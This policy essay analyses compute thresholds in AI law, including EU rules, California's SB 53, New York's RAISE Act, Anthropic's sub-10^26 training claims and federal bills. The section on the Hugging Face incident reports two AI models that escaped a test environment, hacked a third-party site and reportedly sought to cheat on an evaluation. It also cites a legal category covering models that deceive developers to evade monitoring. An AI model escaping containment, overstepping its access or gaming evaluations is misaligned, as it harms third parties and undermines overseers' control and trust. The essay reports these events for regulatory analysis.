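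A better reason for caution about raising the threshold to 10^26 is that algorithms have improved since legislators chose 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations today is far more capable than one trained with that amount in 2023, yet the higher threshold would exempt it from the extra duties. That exemption is acceptable if the aim is to watch the newest and least understood models, but not if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone cause serious harm. The Act's wording partly supports both aims, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models but also describes systemic risk in terms of harm to public health, safety and security.

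The Commission could partly reconcile them by raising the threshold to 10^26 and designating dangerous models below it one by one. It would then have to decide, quickly enough to matter, how to apply the criteria in Annex XIII. According to LexisNexis, the threshold review became a priority for 2026 in the same note that postponed work on systemic-risk criteria.

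## California's SB 53: a compute line, a revenue line and the incidents outside them

The EU decides which developers have the heaviest duties by looking at their models. California also looks at the company's income. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and reuses the figure of 10^26 operations from President Biden's revoked order. The California Department of Technology, which has to review the law's definitions every year, lists the ones that determine its scope:

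- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

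Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists further duties for large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

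### What counts towards 10^26

Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The proposed federal reporting rule left open whether pre-training and later training should be added together.

Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open model whose original training took 2 × 10^26 operations. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the original training run counts. But the firm doesn't seem to be a frontier developer, because it has used far fewer than 10^26 operations itself. California's definition of a developer thus exempts small modifiers without a rule like the European one, which sets a threshold at a third of the original compute.

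SB 53 has a similar gap when two companies train the same model in succession. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the model's total is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations itself. On the natural reading of the definitions, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for that model.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method of counting compute or a margin of error. The European Commission's guidelines individually address synthetic data, discarded samples, merged models and failed experiments, while the Californian definition mentions none of them. Two companies could therefore do nearly the same work and honestly arrive at different totals. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely. The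 law includes "reinforcement learning" without qualification, so the operations used to generate the attempts should probably count. If the developer instead generates the attempts beforehand, saves the best ones and fine-tunes on them, the generation looks more like preparing data, which the law doesn't mention.

Distillation is easier to classify, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs is a new model with its own parameters and is hard to call a modification of the larger one. Only the small model's own training would count toward the compute threshold, however much of its ability came from the larger model.

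SB 53 is also limited to foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on gene sequences would probably fail these conditions, whatever its compute. The 2023 federal order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The omission is odd because the law's list of catastrophic risks begins with expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

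### Revenue as a second test

An earlier version of the bill defined large developers by compute alone. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. The revenue threshold is therefore based on which developers can afford to comply and has no direct connection with how dangerous a model is.

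| | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | a model's likely capability | a company's ability to carry the duties |
| When the developer knows | when it plans the training run | when the previous year's accounts are ready |
| Who else has the records | usually nobody, except a cloud provider | tax authorities, investors, often auditors |
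| How to get under it | train with less, or count differently | earn less |

Companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities, lenders and investors, using settled accounting rules. An official who doubts the figure can ask for the accounts. A company also can't easily avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts too.

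SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose how many operations went into a training run, since training compute is not among the required contents of the report that accompanies a new model. Suppose a company's engineers conclude that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations, when a better count would have given 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26. The company publishes nothing, and the state can't distinguish it from a company without a frontier model. The law protects safety staff who disclose violations to the attorney general, so an employee might report the mistake, but only if they knew about the count and had reason to doubt it.

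One weakness of the revenue line is that it misses well-funded companies with no sales. At the hourly chip price Clark used for the federal threshold, a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million to $144 million, depending on how fast the chips ran, and investors could easily provide that. A company funded this way would be a frontier developer and would have to publish short reports, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to summarise any risk assessments, even if its model were the strongest in the world.

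The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Young AI companies can grow that fast, so the delay could cover most of the period when a new model is least understood.

The full duties apply only to a company that meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. This reduces over-inclusion, because the duties don't cover a retailer with large sales or a university with a large computer. But it increases under-inclusion, because a company avoids the full duties by missing either threshold. The California Legislature accepted this knowingly. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

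### New York drops its cost test

Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York had already passed its own bill with different tests, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

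| | RAISE Act as first passed | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | over 10^26 operations |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | included if the distillation cost over $5 million in compute | no separate rule |
| Large developer | over $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | over $500 million in yearly revenue |

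The law firm Alston & Bird describes the original tests, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes their removal.

A cost test depends on prices and efficiency as well as the amount of computation. With Clark's assumptions, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model just above the compute threshold would have fallen below the $100 million cost threshold and not been covered. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on its chips, the same number of operations would cost about $144 million, enough for the model to be covered. The original law would therefore have treated two developers differently for the same amount of computation, covering only the less efficient one. As chips get cheaper, $100 million also buys more compute. That would have kept the number of covered models down without an amendment, but it would also have exempted models at least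 as capable as those covered before.

New York's original distillation clause was meant to close a gap that California leaves open. In the example from the discussion of the EU's rules, a company uses 3.7 × 10^24 operations to produce a small model from a much larger one. That is less than a twenty-fifth of the Californian threshold, and the larger model's compute doesn't count toward it. Under the New York clause, coverage would have depended on whether the work cost more than $5 million. It would cost about $2.6 million at Clark's price and about $5.3 million at DeepSeek's speed, so the clause would have covered the model only if the chips ran slowly.

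The clause would also have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to establish that a model was distilled from a frontier model, and training text doesn't reliably show where it came from. A developer can mix a rival's outputs with other data, or train on web pages that happen to contain them. Dropping the clause made the law simpler to apply but left New York without a specific way to regulate small models that get much of their ability from large ones.

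The change from compute spending to revenue also means that a company with $1 billion in compute bills and hardly any sales no longer counts as a large developer. Both laws are mainly concerned with what companies build, and compute spending measures that more directly than revenue does. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the change may make it easier for companies to comply in several states.

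Illinois has followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois law and the other two as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Because California and New York use the same threshold, companies can count a model's compute once for both. But the match is not additional evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because New York aligned its law with California's, and California adopted a figure that the federal order had meant as a stopgap. If the number turns out to be wrong, each legislature will have to correct it separately.

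### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models exploited a security flaw and were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

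"Threshold" could refer to the compute line or to the amount of harm that makes an incident reportable. The text of the law points to the harm. A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what the term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
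- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was reported hurt. The law associates cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision with catastrophic risk, but this one fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the incident, because it doesn't require any harm. Applying it would require showing that the models had deceived OpenAI, which takes more than breaking out through a security flaw, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could try to argue this, but the state evidently didn't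 accept it.

The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the hack. The two models may or may not have been above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if both had taken 10^27 to train, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the hack, so a lower threshold wouldn't have helped.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the Hugging Face incident. Between July and September 2025, legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. This change removed near misses like the one at Hugging Face, which are particularly useful to a regulator because they show how a disaster could happen before one does.

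California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked for recommendations on changing the state's AI safety laws. It named four subjects, none of which was the compute line or the revenue line. One was a wider definition of critical safety incidents, which would include loss of control and cover the recent cases.

OpenAI had asked for changes in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The law already covers internal models to some extent, through the regular risk summaries that large developers send to the state. But those summaries describe expected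 risks, rather than reporting that a model has just broken into another company.

SB 53's compute line may not cover a model that is still being trained. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that total. Suppose a model escapes after 6 × 10^25 operations of a planned 2 × 10^26. Its developer already counts as a frontier developer, because that definition includes anyone who has started a training run and intends to use enough compute. But the model itself arguably isn't a frontier model yet, and developers have to report only incidents involving frontier models. The law encourages them to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Defining a frontier model by its planned compute as well would fix this without changing the 10^26 threshold.

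### The yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update its definitions. The department has to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations, following a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
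- how far a developer can tell in advance whether it will be covered, with earlier answers preferred
- how complicated the test is, with simpler ones preferred
- "external verifiability", meaning whether anyone other than the developer can check the result

These criteria overlap with the qualities that Heim and Koessler, and Bommasani and colleagues, look for in a threshold, and the present tests meet them unevenly. Training compute does well on early knowledge, because a developer has to plan a large run. It does less well on simplicity, since the law doesn't specify how to treat the harder items, and badly on external verifiability while developers keep both the total and the records private. Revenue does well on simplicity and verifiability, though a company close to the line may have to wait for the year's final figures to know whether it has crossed it.

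None of the five criteria concerns whether a test picks out the more dangerous models. Taken alone, they would favour revenue over compute, a strange basis for a law about catastrophic risk. The connection with AI comes from the general instruction to the department to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development and that the definitions reflect technological change and the scientific literature. California therefore has a fixed number but asks the department to keep it in line with the frontier, which is a relative concept.

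That instruction suggests raising the compute line over time. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 operations to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and it would be hard to call them all frontier models. But as in the EU, a higher line would also exempt older models that are still as capable as they were. The department has to decide whether the law is about the newest models or dangerous ones, and the word "frontier" suggests the newest.

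The federal criterion is currently of little help to California. The White House's 2026 order uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". California could hardly write that test into its law and still claim that developers can predict the result or that outsiders can check it.

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. California's arrangement gives companies more certainty and keeps the decision with elected representatives, but a threshold that everyone agrees is out of date stays in force until a new bill passes.

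The department invited comments until June 2026 through an online form that covers all three definitions. It told people not to include confidential or proprietary information because it plans to publish the responses. Companies therefore couldn't use the form to submit the best evidence about where a compute line should lie, the actual compute totals for their own models, unless they were willing to make those totals public.

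### The November reports and a bill for a lower line

In November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. Under these recommendations, as the governor's office summarises them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

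The phrase "all AI companies" probably contrasts standards set by the state with the present system, in which each company writes its own framework. The experts are unlikely to have meant it literally, because that would remove thresholds and cover every start-up that makes a spam filter, whereas the same summary describes the aim as oversight of powerful models. Any law based on the recommendations would still have to specify which companies it covers.

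*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the same month, treats that choice as one of the most important in implementing SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that early decisions, including which companies the law should cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies then check the claims.

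If the state mainly wants to learn about new risks, it makes sense to ask the companies with the newest models first, which gives some support to a frontier category. This purpose also makes the choice of incidents more important, because if companies report only after someone has been hurt, the state gets the evidence late. The principle of checking companies' claims should also apply to the compute count, since a company that is wrongly left out makes none of the other disclosures.

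On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite the law. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, place independent evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. It would also treat the use of AI to build ever better AI as a catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, which carries out the November recommendations and in places goes further.

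Lowering the compute threshold would go against the idea of a law that covers only frontier models. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it would roughly triple the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026. The burden would depend on which duties apply based on compute alone and which also depend on a company's size. Mowshowitz expects the meaningful restrictions to fall only on the leading laboratories.

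The best argument for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations is that developers now need less compute to train a model of a given ability. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a model trained with 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 at the time of the federal order in October 2023. On that assumption, the lower threshold would restore some of the reach that 10^26 had when it was new. It would also match the EU's threshold, although a company could still have to count its compute separately for each law unless California adopted the European rules on synthetic data and other disputed items. Finally, it would cover capable models below the current threshold, which by Anthropic's account include Claude models.

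## Claude models trained below 10^26: when compute stops tracking capability

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took considerably fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

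McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and he credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If he is right, a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California's or New York's law, since both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### What McCandlish disclosed

His statement gives only an upper limit, and only for "most" models. He didn't name them or give totals, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular Claude model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^25. The strongest models may well be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than that, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that several earlier Opus models took less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, which is consistent with McCandlish's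 remark about overestimates.

McCandlish's original statement didn't include a counting rule either. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the post Nesov was answering, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That removes the biggest doubt, but it's still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute for synthetic data, discarded samples or any larger model that it distilled. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from the base version of Mythos 5. If so, Opus could be below 10^26 partly because the count leaves out the compute used to train Mythos.

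Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's account in March 2025. At the chip prices used above for the US order, $30 million buys roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. Some probably are, but most of those released in 2026 evidently still used less than 10^26 operations.

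The European Commission may know more than the public does, because Anthropic should have reported to it the total training compute of every Claude model sold in Europe that falls between the European and American thresholds.

McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 line for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated. That is doubtful for SB 53, because the law's definition of an incident excluded the hack regardless of how much compute was used to train OpenAI's models. His broader point, that a 10^26 line misses capable models, doesn't depend on this example.

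### Better algorithms

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. It may be a new architecture, such as mixture-of-experts, cleaner training text, or a better way of adjusting the parameters. Researchers express the gain as a multiplier, so a method that needs a third of the operations has a multiplier of three.

The estimate cited earlier, a doubling every nine months, comes to about 2.5 times a year. Nesov guesses that the improvements available in 2026 were worth about three times. His figure is an outsider's inference from published charts, so it is weak evidence for an exact rate, but it suggests that progress has at least not slowed. Small differences in the yearly rate add up quickly:

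| Yearly gain | What once took 10^26 operations takes, three years later | A new 10^26 model matches an old one of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 2.5 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a regulator who wanted the 10^26 threshold to correspond to the same capability would have to divide it by 27 after three years. Lowering it to 10^25 would not be enough, because that is only a tenfold cut.

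In November 2026 OpenAI released the pre-training loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Better algorithms and larger training runs both lower the loss, and these figures don't show how much of the drop came from each. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. McCandlish's statement supports that view for Anthropic.

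Efficiency also differs between developers at any one time. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the Gopher paper described no obvious method to explain the gap. A tenfold difference is as large as two or three years of progress, though this comparison covers only one benchmark and the models are old.

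Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do. If so, a compute threshold is most lenient for Anthropic, which can train a more capable model than its rivals can without crossing it.

McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research into better algorithms, which could speed up these gains without larger training runs. A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as dividing the threshold by 2.5 each year, but the schedule would fall behind if the gains accelerated.

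According to Epoch AI, if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could cope by updating the compute threshold from time to time. Distillation and reasoning are harder to deal with because they change which compute matters.

### Distillation, and whether the teacher's compute counts

A distilled model, or "student", can learn from text generated by a larger "teacher" model or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

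Training a model on a stronger model's answers can take little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1, a reasoning model built on V3, to produce about 800,000 worked answers and fine-tuned six existing open models on them, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the original Qwen model without using R1's answers, and that version solved 47 per cent.

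DeepSeek did not publish a compute total for the student, but the short formula gives rough figures if we assume that answers average 5,000 tokens and that the student trains on each answer twice.

| Work behind the 32-billion-parameter student | Operations |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's original training of Qwen2.5-32B, on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| R1 writing the 800,000 answers | 3 × 10^20 |
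| Fine-tuning the student on them | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher (V3 plus reinforcement learning) | about 4 × 10^24 |

The distillation itself added about 0.05 per cent to the compute behind the Qwen model. That increase is too small to register under any compute threshold, and it is far below the one-third of original compute at which the European guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as a new provider.

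Adding the teacher's training roughly doubles the total, from 3.5 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24 operations. The proportional increase is much larger for a smaller student. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has a total of about 1.6 × 10^23 operations without the teacher and 4.2 × 10^24 with it, 26 times as much.

As with the European rules, neither count is satisfactory: one ignores the source of most of the student's new ability, and the other makes every student look at least as large as R1. A developer may also be unable to calculate a total that includes the teacher. DeepSeek owned the teacher in this case, but a company that trains on the answers of a rival's closed model has no way to know what the rival's training took. (New York's abandoned distillation clause used the cost of the distillation instead.)

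A law that covers the teacher gives partial protection. Students seldom do much better than their teachers, so testers will usually find a dangerous ability in the teacher first. This works even if the company never sells the teacher, provided the law covers models used internally. Epoch AI mentions that Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models by distilling them from the larger Behemoth. But testing the teacher doesn't limit who can use the student, which may be small enough to run on a single computer and may lack the teacher's safeguards.

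Other uses of compute also make a model more capable without adding much to its official total. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. The 2023 US order didn't count compute used to generate such data. The European count leaves out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models with part of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

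### Reasoning models and inference compute

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers teach it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which is part of training. Writing out the steps then uses extra inference compute for each question.

Reasoning training has taken surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using that compute for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

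Newer figures show the same thing from another angle. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's release of its loss data with an article of his own. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of it, gives the pre-training loss of four OpenAI models (lower is better) and their scores on a general capability index (higher is better):

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
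|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal after pre-training but ended up 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four models but scored below both reasoning models.

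OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results by putting more post-training into a smaller model. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 10 per cent of total compute soon becomes most of it. After that it can only grow as fast as the company's whole budget, and total compute may again be a better guide to which of a company's models is strongest.

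Inference is a different matter, since *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that counts it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token:

- a plain answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations
- a reasoned answer of 50,000 tokens takes 10^16
- a thousand attempts at reasoning, from which the user keeps the best, take 10^19

The last of these uses 100,000 times as much compute as the plain answer, but still only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. It would take one chip about seven hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved in training V3, and longer in practice because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

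A developer can therefore make up for less training compute by using more compute when the model answers. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers at once may take only 10^24 if it can reason at length and try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 operations would be a factor of ten below even the European threshold. The substitution should work best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or in testing whether a cyberattack succeeded.

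Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it much better at programming without further training.

Adding inference compute to the thresholds would be difficult because the total depends on how many people use a model. A popular chatbot that mostly suggests recipes would far exceed a hacking tool with ten customers. The most compute that a developer lets a user apply to a single task would be a closer measure of the risk. Developers could report this limit before release, but it wouldn't bind anyone who downloads the weights. *Beyond Training* also points out that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

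### Is compute still worth using as a filter?

The debate about compute thresholds began before most of this evidence existed. In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that such thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. She also objected that thresholds don't account for what developers and users do with a model after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around larger pre-training runs just as companies turned to reasoning.

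Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination to determine which safeguards a model needs. The filter has to keep the number of examinations manageable without missing dangerous models, which it can do even if compute doesn't rank models correctly.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article in Transformer, argues that without compute thresholds as a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such danger. It adds that only the largest companies could afford this.

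The 2026 evidence supports Hooker on the main factual question. Transformer's argument relied on the observation that "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute". McCandlish's statement contradicts this for the 10^26 line if some of the models he had in mind were at the frontier. GPT-5 is a counterexample within a single company. Hooker's objection about use after training also looks stronger now that the amount of reasoning matters so much. But most of this evidence concerns general capability, and it doesn't establish that any particular Claude model below 10^26 is dangerous.

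There is still a practical argument for a filter, because someone has to decide which models to test, and none of the evidence makes it easier to test them all. McCandlish himself calls compute an important foundation of AI development, and Anthropic wants to move the threshold rather than abolish it. A threshold of 10^25 would probably catch most of the Claude models that a threshold of 10^26 misses. It would also require more testing, since Kumar and Manning forecast about three times as many models above the lower threshold as above the higher one.

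Transformer's suggestion that the threshold should slowly rise has held up less well. It made sense if each new danger would appear first in the largest model yet. But with efficiency improving two- or threefold a year, a rising threshold could exempt new models that are more capable than the ones it covered before. To prevent this, the article proposed also covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, an idea borrowed from versions of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. It called this "a bit of a fudge", but the provision now seems essential, even though it brings back the uncertainty of relative definitions.

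Epoch AI proposes three ways to fix compute thresholds. Researchers could find out how much each use of compute contributes to capability, regulators could combine compute with benchmarks and expert testing, and laws could apply to uses of AI or to whole companies. The first is the hardest. A weighted count might treat one operation of reasoning training as worth ten of pre-training, but the right weight depends on the quality of the base model and the reward model. Two companies would therefore need different weights, and each would have a reason to argue for a low one.

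Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested replacing compute with pre-training loss for some purposes. Companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't go past one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so a limit based on it wouldn't go out of date the way a compute limit does.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as comparing GPT-4o and o3 shows. Developers can change the measured loss by arranging the training or formatting the test differently, and a limit on pre-training would encourage more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on their own private code,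 so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would describe the danger better than any single number, but would be much harder for a company to calculate before training.

### 10^25 or 10^26 in Congress

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, and by October a federal bill it had written with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress.

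David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected immediately. In a 17 October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that the leading models are at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

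McCandlish's statement, made four days later, weakens the first half of that argument. Some companies' largest models may well have taken 10^27 operations to train. But if Claude models trained with less than 10^26 were also at the frontier, then reaching the frontier took less than ten times 10^25 operations, at least for the most efficient developer.

The point about cost is stronger. The chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million to $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Whether the law would burden them depends on Anthropic's other recommendation, that it apply only to large developers. If the bar for a large developer is high enough, a start-up could train at 10^25 without any of the main duties until it grew. Sacks's word "eventually" is fair in that compute keeps getting cheaper and some start-ups grow, but a start-up that has become a large company is no longer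 the kind of firm he says he wants to protect.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because efficient training has kept more of its models below 10^26. That is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to hurt competitors, but it isn't conclusive, because a rule can cover more of Anthropic's models than anyone else's and still cost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a smaller rival.

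The main bill before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), keeps the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act*, from Trahan's office, defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, including the same threshold. The count includes the original training and major updates, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

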